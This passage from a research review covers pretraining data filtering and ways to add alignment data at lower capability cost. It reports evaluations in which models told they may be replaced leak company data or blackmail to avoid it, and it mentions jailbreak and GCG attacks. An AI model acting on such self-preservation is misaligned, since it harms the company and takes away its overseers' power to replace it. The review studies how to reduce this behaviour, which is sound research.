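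Post-training with direct preference optimisation was also rather ineffective, reducing the clean model's ToxiGen score only from 41.4 to 38.9. A modern pipeline would presumably do much better, and the advantage of pretraining on toxic text might then shrink or disappear.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

The case for removal is stronger when the harm comes from factual knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. They used a language model to draw up a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms from relevant papers. Their strict filter removed every document with at least two of these terms, which amounted to 8.4% of pretraining documents and 9.4% of midtraining documents. A gentler filter removed only those that a classifier also flagged as dangerous.

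All models trained on 550 billion tokens, so those trained on filtered data repeated a little of the remaining text. The next table gives accuracy in percent. The hazardous knowledge column averages two versions of WMDP-Bio, a test whose questions are proxies for dangerous ones.

| Pretraining filter | Midtraining filter | Hazardous knowledge | MMLU | PIQA | Lambada | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
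| None | None | 39.7 | 44.9 | 76.4 | 47.1 | 55.8 |
| Strict | Strict | 29.9 | 43.2 | 75.7 | 47.3 | 55.9 |
| Strict | Gentle | 30.4 | 44.8 | 76.9 | 54.1 | 55.8 |
| Gentle | Gentle | 30.5 | 43.9 | 78.4 | 51.8 | 55.4 |
| Gentle | Strict | 31.0 | 43.2 | 77.2 | 48.9 | 55.7 |

Every filter lowered the model's score on hazardous knowledge most of the way to the 25% expected from guessing. The average score on the four general tests ranged from 0.5 points below the baseline to 1.8 above, which O'Brien and colleagues describe as no observed degradation of unrelated capabilities. The gains come mainly from Lambada, a word-prediction test, where one filtered model beat the baseline by seven points. Removing biology papers is unlikely to make a model better at completing stories, so this gain looks like variation between runs. Without Lambada, the average ranges from 0.8 points below the baseline to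 0.2 above.

MMLU scores fell in all four filtered models, by 0.1 to 1.8 points. Four of the test's 57 subjects are biological, which could explain part of the drop. Even if all five models were equally good, the baseline would score highest one time in five. If each test counts as a separate objective, none of the filtered models dominates the baseline, but filtering greatly reduces hazardous knowledge with a small and uncertain loss on MMLU.

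The reduction is also hard to undo. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant biology, over ten times more than models with the best post-training defences. But filtering offers no protection when an attacker puts the missing facts into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues also added documents with false biology during midtraining, and this often raised scores on the hazardous questions. Running the filters took less than 1% of the training compute.

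In the same month, Anthropic reported a similar experiment in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then pretrained models from scratch. Accuracy on harmful questions fell by 33% relative to chance, but the absolute drop was only 2.9 points, from 33.7% to 30.8%, according to an unofficial summary of their post. If guessing scores 25%, the margin over chance shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8. According to the same summary, scores on MMLU, code and prose held up.

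Companies already filter pretraining data, but publish little about the effects. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI states in the documentation for its open-weight model that it filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of the pretraining data.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Filters that remove whole documents discard a lot of harmless text. In a test that included web pages, the blocklist from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the target documents, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. Even a perfect document classifier would discard harmless text, because dangerous passages appear in otherwise useful pages.

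If a fraction *f* of a document's tokens is harmful, removing the document discards (1 − *f*)/*f* harmless tokens for each harmful one. A page of history with one paragraph on culturing a pathogen might have *f* = 0.05, so removing it discards 19 harmless tokens for each harmful one. A token filter with 90% precision discards about one harmless token for every nine harmful ones. It can also catch stray harmful sentences that a document filter misses. Models learn from such scattered text. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from short quotations in English pages.

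Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested token-level filtering with medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They wanted models to know as little medicine as possible and still be good at biology. A small classifier labelled every token in the corpus using the text on both sides of it. In one version, they masked the loss on medical tokens, as Minder and colleagues did for whole documents. In another, they also replaced those tokens with a placeholder so that the model never saw them.

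To measure the trade-off, the researchers varied the classifier's threshold so that it removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and trained a 521-million-parameter model at each setting. They measured loss on medical papers, which should be high, and on biology papers, which should be low. For the same increase in medical loss, token filtering raised biology loss less than document filtering did. Stricter thresholds still raised loss on everything, so even token filtering weakens knowledge the developer wants to keep when it is applied aggressively.

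The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grows with model size. Rathi and Radford estimated that, at 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model would need about one thirtieth of the compute of a document-filtered model to match its loss on medical text. When they replaced medical tokens instead, the fraction was less than one seven-thousandth. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Token filtering lowered biology scores slightly and had no visible effect on scores in other sciences or the humanities.

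A model can learn when to refuse medical questions even without medical knowledge. After refusal training, the model with replaced tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and hardly ever refused ordinary ones. The model with filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that the model with replaced tokens did well because a model can easily tell words it has trained on from words it hasn't. The same models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so the approach wouldn't help a developer who wants a model to refuse one medical topic and answer another.

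Medicine may be an easy case to filter, since its vocabulary is distinctive and good labels are available. Random label errors quickly made the filter less effective. A classifier also finds tokens that are *about* a subject, which may not be the tokens that teach a model to do something dangerous.

### A dose-response curve from image models

Studies of text filters rarely vary the harmful share of the training data in small steps while keeping everything else fixed. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) did this for models that generate images from written prompts. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on about 8 million images, varied the share that was violent, sexual or otherwise unsafe, and used a classifier to judge 10,000 generated images per model. Nine in ten prompts were meant to elicit something unsafe.

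| Unsafe training images | 0% | 1.2% | 5% | 9.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe outputs, all prompts | 16.6% | 20.6% | 25.5% | 26.4% |
| Unsafe outputs, adversarial prompts | 18.3% | 22.8% | 28.2% | 29.2% |
| Unsafe outputs, harmless prompts | 1.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Distance from real photographs (FID, lower is better) | 28.1 | 27.9 | 28.0 | 27.7 |

The curve is steep at first and then almost flat. The first 1.2 points of unsafe images raised unsafe outputs by 4 points, while going from 5% to 9.6% added less than one. Friedrich and colleagues fitted a saturating curve,

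$$q(p) = q_0 + \Delta q_{\max}\,\frac{p^n}{h^n + p^n},$$

where *p* is the unsafe share, *q*<sub>0</sub> = 16.6% is the rate with no unsafe images, Δ*q*<sub>max</sub> = 10.6 points is the most that unsafe images can add, and *n* = 1.16 sets the steepness. The effect reaches half its maximum at *h* = 1.2%. On this curve, a developer who halves the unsafe share of a very dirty corpus gains almost nothing, and most of the benefit comes from removing the last percent or two.

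The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. With the same 96,000 unsafe images, 20.6% of outputs were unsafe when the corpus held 8 million images, and 26.2% when it held 1 million. Training twice as long at a share of 0.6% barely changed the rate, from 18.4% to 18.8%. If text behaves similarly, small proxy models could give a fair estimate of a filter's effect at full scale.

Filtering didn't visibly reduce image quality, but it didn't make the model safe either. After every image that any of four classifiers flagged was removed, 13.6% of outputs were still unsafe, perhaps because the model can combine harmless elements into a harmful picture. Fine-tuning the model trained without unsafe images on entirely safe images raised its rate of unsafe outputs from 16.6% to 25.3%.

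Several of these results may not carry over to text. The image model interprets prompts with a separate, frozen text encoder, which filtering images can't damage. A language model, however, learns both to understand abuse and to produce it from the same text. The quality scores measure realism and fit to the prompt, not the kind of factual knowledge that a text filter might remove. Friedrich and colleagues also did not test whether training on unsafe images makes a model easier to steer away from them, which is where Li and colleagues found their benefit. The fitted curve's numbers depend on the prompts and the classifier, so only its general shape is a reasonable guess for text.

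### Which harm the filter should prevent

The arguments for removing harmful text and for keeping some of it are mostly about different harms. O'Brien and colleagues, like Rathi and Radford, measure a model's knowledge, while Li and colleagues measure how it tends to behave.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this explains the conflicting results. Precise facts, such as how to modify a virus, come from a small set of documents, and a model that isn't trained on those documents can't easily infer the facts. Toxicity requires no special knowledge, only ordinary words and attitudes found throughout the corpus, which is why the model trained only on clean text still had a toxicity score of 41. Removing the worst examples therefore leaves the model largely able to produce toxic text, but takes away some of what it needs to recognise such text. This account fits Maini and colleagues' finding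 that training only on text rated safe made their model easier to attack.

Longpre and colleagues and Friedrich and colleagues both found that filters reduce bad behaviour in models that get no further training. The claim that toxic text helps depends on how models behave after post-training, and so far it rests mainly on one set of small models. The evidence for removing dangerous knowledge is better, because several groups found the effect and it persisted despite determined attempts to reverse it.

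For most developers, the measured gains and costs favour removing dangerous technical passages, where possible by filtering individual tokens rather than whole documents, and being much more cautious about filtering for tone. Developers releasing open weights gain the most from removal, because anyone can fine-tune their models to stop refusing. Abusive text can stay at roughly its natural share of the data, perhaps with annotations, unless tests after post-training show that removing it helps.

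Text about misbehaving AI is harder to classify. It could teach a tendency, as toxic text does, or specific knowledge, such as how developers test for deception. Tice and colleagues' filtered models are a first step toward finding out which, but a keyword filter removes both kinds of text at once, so it can't separate their effects.

Removing dual-use knowledge will probably continue to do the most damage to useful capabilities, since the virology that helps someone build a weapon also helps someone design a vaccine. Anthropic, describing an alternative to data filtering called GRAM, warns that some dual-use capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly. A developer who filters virology should therefore test ordinary biology separately, because a loss there could easily go unnoticed in a general average.

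## Lowering the cost through dose, timing and loss weights

A developer whose sweep shows that alignment data reduces capability can keep the data but use less of it, move it to another stage of training, or change how strongly each source's errors count in the training loss. There is evidence on all three options, but most of it covers only safety or only capability.

### Smaller doses

The benefit of reducing the dose depends on how large it already is. On the curves fitted earlier to the invented sweep, cutting the share from 2% to 1% regains about one capability point and loses about four safety points, while cutting it from 1% to 0.5% regains only half a capability point and loses nearly nine safety points. Reducing an already small dose is therefore a poor trade-off unless the developer also improves the remaining documents.

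Some published doses are far below 1%. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained two Qwen models on 41 million tokens of synthetic documents about a model spec, a text describing how a developer wants the model to behave. They then fine-tuned the models on short conversations that followed the spec. In the test, the model runs a company's email, reads that it may be replaced, and can do something harmful to prevent this, such as leaking company data. The misalignment rate fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on answers with written reasoning, without the documents, left the rates at 48% and 14%, respectively.

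Alibaba's Qwen team reports 18 trillion pretraining tokens for Qwen2.5 and 36 trillion for Qwen3, so the documents made up about 0.0002% and 0.0001% of pretraining overall. The late doses that Tice and colleagues used, at about 0.1%, were some 400 times larger than the Qwen2.5 share. Displacement is irrelevant at this scale, but interference or a late shift in distribution could still do harm. Li and colleagues give no capability scores in their post on the method. When they say it "Pareto dominates", they are comparing misalignment with the amount of fine-tuning data, not with capability.

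Another reason the dose was small is that the task was narrow. The spec dealt with self-preservation and goal-guarding, the same behaviors the test measures. A spec that also covered honesty, privacy and dangerous requests would presumably need more documents.

These documents might also lower the total alignment tax by replacing fine-tuning. With them, Qwen2.5-32B needed about one fortieth as many fine-tuning examples to reach a given misalignment rate. Qwen3-32B needed one sixtieth as many when the examples had no written reasoning and one tenth as many when they did. Fine-tuning on safety data has produced some of the clearest capability losses on record, so replacing it with these documents could reduce the overall loss, though someone would have to measure the net effect. With enough reasoning examples (the sweep went up to 80,000), Qwen3-32B came close to zero misalignment with or without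 the documents.

Anthropic used larger doses on its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that 14 million tokens of stories about a well-behaved AI significantly lowered misalignment, although the stories did not target the test scenarios. A larger collection of stories and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants the model to have, cut the rate of blackmail in one test from 65% to 19%. The rate was still falling at 350 million tokens. Anthropic doesn't publish how many tokens it uses to pretrain Claude, so the share these documents would make up is unknown, but 350 million would be 0.0035% of 10 trillion tokens. Kutasov and colleagues report no capability scores either.

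Anthropic found that the gain survived reinforcement learning in a small Claude model, whereas OpenAI found little lasting benefit from 340 million tokens of documents. Anthropic's reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness, while OpenAI's did not cover safety. The effect of a small dose may last only if later training reinforces the same behavior.

### Better text instead of more text

Kutasov and colleagues also measured how much better chat transcripts can make up for having fewer of them in fine-tuning. Training on about 30 million tokens in which the assistant declines to do something unethical, in a scenario much like the test, reduced misalignment only from 22% to 15%. When they regenerated the answers so that the assistant reasoned about its values, the rate dropped to about 3%, and with 85 million tokens it reached about 1%.

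Three million tokens of a different kind of conversation, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, did as well as the earlier 85 million. The resulting model also scored better on a broader alignment assessment. Most of the effect depended on the last step of the pipeline, where Claude rewrote each answer while referring to the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%.

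The same probably holds to some degree for pretraining documents. Li and colleagues compared specs using equal numbers of training tokens. Models trained on bare rules sometimes reinterpreted a safety rule to justify a harmful action. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate was 20% with bare rules, 12% when the spec added more detailed rules, and 2% when it explained the values behind them. Still, Anthropic's results kept improving as the document collection grew, so nobody has shown that a developer can make a collection 28 times smaller without getting worse results.

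### Starting later

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested timing directly in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They trained four models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each. The safety data were rewritten pages, refusals and moral education from Maini and colleagues' SafeLM project. Three models switched from text rated safe to a mixture that included the safety data, after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens. The fourth trained only on the text rated safe.

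The best starting point depended on the decoding method. Under ordinary sampling, starting at 20% or 60% produced the safest base and instruction-tuned models, and starting at 20% was best after further fine-tuning on school mathematics. With SafeBeam, which avoids continuations likely to lead to a warning tag, starting immediately was generally best, but starting at 20% or 60% gave better resistance to GCG attacks.

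The capability scores give no reason to delay. The last column averages the five benchmarks other than GSM8K and TriviaQA.

| Start of safety data | Tokens trained on the mixture with safety data | Average of seven benchmarks | GSM8K | TriviaQA | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 600 billion | 37.2 | 7.4 | 12.7 | 48.1 |
| 20% | 480 billion | 36.7 | 6.1 | 10.0 | 48.2 |
| 60% | 240 billion | 35.6 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 47.5 |
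| Never | 0 | 36.1 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 48.4 |

Nearly all the advantage of starting early over not starting at all comes from factual recall and school mathematics. Sam and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the synthetic text. Rewritten pages could also restore facts that the safe-only corpus lacks, which would explain why the TriviaQA score doubled. But in Maini and colleagues' experiments, adding rewritten pages to safe text lowered the TriviaQA score by more than a point, so both results are tentative. Four runs of one recipe would show about the same 1.6-point spread in the overall average if scores varied by 0.7 points between runs.

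Timing and dose also change together in this design. A model that starts on the safety mixture 60% of the way through training sees only 40% as many tokens of it as a model that starts at the beginning. Sam and colleagues argue that timing must matter too, because safety did not rise steadily with the number of safety tokens. That doesn't quite follow, because the dose itself can have an optimum, as the share of 4chan posts did in the experiments on toxic text. Giving every model the same number of safety tokens would be a cleaner test of timing.

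### The disagreement over late insertion

Tice and colleagues concluded that inserting documents late gives most of the benefit, since a final stage with a tenth of the documents came within two percentage points of their best misalignment rate. Minder and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that values have to be introduced early. On dilemmas their reflections didn't target, the 3-billion-parameter model with reflections from the start chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the one that got the same reflections only in midtraining, which did no better than the baseline.

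| Study | Comparison | Safety after post-training | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | Documents throughout, or a tenth as many in a final stage | Nearly equal (13% and 15% misaligned) | Late is better (down 1.9 points, against 4.6) |
| Minder and colleagues | Reflections throughout, or the same ones in midtraining | Early is better on values, late is at least as good on jailbreaks | Late shows a small drop |
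| Sam and colleagues | Safety data from the start, or from 60% | Depends on the decoding method | Early is better (37.2, against 35.6) |

The results in the capability column don't show whether early or late insertion is better. Capability was higher with late insertion in one study and with early insertion in two, but each study used single pretraining runs, and the differences are small enough that chance could explain much of them.

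The safety results are easier to reconcile because the studies tested different things. Tice and colleagues' scenarios, even those without matching documents, came from the same project as the training data. A model could do well on them by learning how AI systems behave in that kind of story, and recent exposure helps with that. The dilemmas in the other study required the model to apply its values in new situations. Tice and colleagues have released their models, so anyone could run those dilemmas on the early and late versions to see whether the gap appears there too.

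The advantage of starting early also depends on scale. With 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, it was only about 4 points on the dilemmas, so a small trial could easily have missed it. The early models kept their lead on values after Minder and colleagues removed the internal direction that drives refusals, and also after further training on chemistry texts. Resistance to jailbreaks was fragile regardless of timing. After the chemistry training, the success rate of one set of direct requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and mixing in 5% safety examples brought it back to about 2%.

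In midtraining, the late model learned to predict only the reflections, not the documents around them, which complicates the comparison. In a smaller experiment, Minder and colleagues kept the reflections throughout pretraining but removed the loss on harmful documents, and the model's score on the constitution test fell nearly to the baseline's. A model may need to learn a document and its reflection together. If so, part of the gap comes from leaving out the loss on the documents, and a late stage with loss on both would do better.

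Whatever its effect on the scores, inserting safety data late lets developers test ways to reduce the trade-off with much less compute. At the scale of Tice and colleagues' runs, a final stage of 1 billion tokens takes about 36 H100-hours, and supervised fine-tuning on 4 billion tokens adds roughly 150. Nine such runs use less than a tenth of the compute for one full pretraining run. The runs being compared can also start from the same checkpoint, so random variation in pretraining doesn't affect the comparison. Training for jailbreak resistance can wait until midtraining, but one study suggests that training for values works better when it starts early.

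### Loss weights

Dose and timing both change which tokens the model sees, and when. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, kept the tokens fixed and changed how strongly each source counts. In ordinary training a mixture weight does two jobs, since a source with a larger share supplies more text and also has more influence on each update. Suppose a batch holds *n* examples, source *i* has mixture weight *k<sub>i</sub>*, and *ĝ<sub>i</sub>* is the average gradient over that source's examples, with the number of examples in brackets. Changing the mixture to new weights *k′<sub>i</sub>* gives the update

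$$\Delta\theta = -\eta \sum_i k'_i\, \hat g_i^{(n k'_i)},$$

where η is the learning rate. Keeping the mixture and multiplying each source's loss by *w<sub>i</sub>* gives

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta \sum_i k_i w_i\, \hat g_i^{(n k_i)}.$$

If *k′<sub>i</sub>* equals *k<sub>i</sub>w<sub>i</sub>*, the two updates are equal on average at any given point in training. Their noise differs because their gradients come from different numbers of examples, and over a whole run the model trains on different amounts of text from each source. With plain gradient descent, loss weights in effect give each source its own learning rate.

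The main experiment trained a model of about 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, with seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics. Doubling the loss weight on mathematics raised MMLU from 31.40 to 32.27 and GSM8K from 27.67 to 38.59. Both scores also rose with two other optimisers, so the gains are less likely to be due to chance. The next table adds other settings, and its third column gives the mathematics share of the tokens that carry loss, after weighting.

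| Knowledge to mathematics | Loss weight on mathematics | Weighted share | Mathematics tokens | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7:1 | 1 | 10% | 3.75 billion | 31.40 | 27.67 |
| 7:1 | 2 | 18% | 3.75 billion | 32.27 | 38.59 |
| 7:1 | 4 | 31% | 3.75 billion | 32.07 | 43.29 |
| 3:1 | 1 | 20% | 7.5 billion | 32.16 | 43.67 |
| 3:1 | 2 | 34% | 7.5 billion | 32.20 | 51.40 |
| 1:1 | 1 | 44% | 15 billion | 31.67 | 59.89 |

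Much of the headline gain did not require loss weights. The plain 3:1 mixture beat the plain 7:1 mixture on both tests and also dominated the 7:1 mixture with a weight of 4. The 7:1 mixture had too little mathematics. Still, a weight of 4 brought it close to the plain 3:1 result with half as many mathematics tokens, which is useful when good data is scarce.

Even so, adjusting mixture weights alone does not seem to give the best attainable trade-off. At 3:1, doubling the loss weight adds nearly eight points on GSM8K without lowering the MMLU score. Linear interpolation between the plain 3:1 and 1:1 mixtures gives an MMLU score about 0.3 points lower at the same GSM8K score. Li and colleagues did not train a plain mixture between those two, so the advantage could be smaller than this estimate.

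They also prove a related result for a simplified model with two sources that never affect each other. If each source in any given mixture is trained at its own best learning rate, no other mixture with a single shared learning rate can match the losses on both sources, because shifting share away from a source makes its gradient noisier and raises the lowest loss it can reach. However, the model excludes interference between sources, which is one of the main worries with alignment data.

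Searching for good loss weights takes extra runs, so Li and colleagues devised a rule, LARE, that sets them during training:

$$w_i = \frac{\ell_i^{-1/2}}{\sum_j \pi_j\, \ell_j^{-1/2}}.$$

Here *ℓ<sub>i</sub>* is a running average of the loss on source *i*, and *π<sub>j</sub>* is source *j*'s share of the tokens that carry loss. The denominator keeps the average weight at one. A source with low loss gets more weight, on the theory that its gradients are less noisy. In a 240-billion-token run that included code, LARE improved scores on all five benchmarks over plain mixing and raised GSM8K from 29.72 to 46.78. Mathematics and code each made up only a sixteenth of that mixture, so a larger share of each might have produced some of the same gain.

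### Loss weights and alignment data

Li and colleagues tested only knowledge, mathematics and code, not safety. The closest precedents with alignment data used cruder methods. Two of the methods that Korbak and colleagues compared in 2023 gave more weight to text with better preference scores, but neither did as well on toxicity as tagging the text. Masking, which sets the loss weight to zero, worked well when Rathi and Radford used it to keep a model from learning medicine, but badly when Minder and colleagues applied it to the harmful documents that their reflections were about.

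A developer could also halve the share of alignment data and double its loss weight. This would keep the data's average influence on each update the same while halving the amount of other data it displaces. In a run of 500 billion tokens with a 1% share, this would lower the loss by only about 0.0002 nats, so the main benefit would be needing fewer good alignment documents. If interference causes the capability loss, doubling the weight would probably preserve the interference too, and the developer should try a weight below one.

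A more promising use is to raise the loss weight on data for whatever skill the alignment data has damaged. If the GSM8K score has dropped by two points, a somewhat higher weight on mathematics data may restore it without changing the alignment data. The baseline needs the same weights, or the gain from better weighting could hide a remaining alignment tax.

LARE is a doubtful choice for alignment data. Synthetic stories are usually more predictable than web pages, so the rule would give them extra weight whether or not that improved the model. If the loss were 1.6 nats on the stories and 2.5 on web pages, each story token would count 25% more than a web token. A fixed weight, chosen by testing safety and capability together, is easier to justify.

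### An order of steps

A developer who has found a cost could proceed in this order, which puts the cheaper experiments first where possible:

1. Rescore the existing models in bits per byte, then repeat post-training with new seeds in both arms. A drop that disappears was noise or trouble with the answer format.
2. Swap the alignment data for neutral synthetic text. If the drop remains, spread the data over more of the run or mix more ordinary text into the late stage. If it disappears, the content is at fault.
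3. Improve the documents and halve the dose. Keep the smaller dose only if the post-trained model still does well on a safety test that the documents don't resemble.
4. Try another stage. Midtraining is the natural choice if jailbreaks are the main concern. For values, compare it with an early start at the largest scale the budget allows, since small models understated the difference.
5. Raise the loss weight on the damaged skill in both arms, or lower the weight on the alignment data.
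6. Train the chosen recipe again from new seeds, and apply the non-inferiority margin set before the first sweep.
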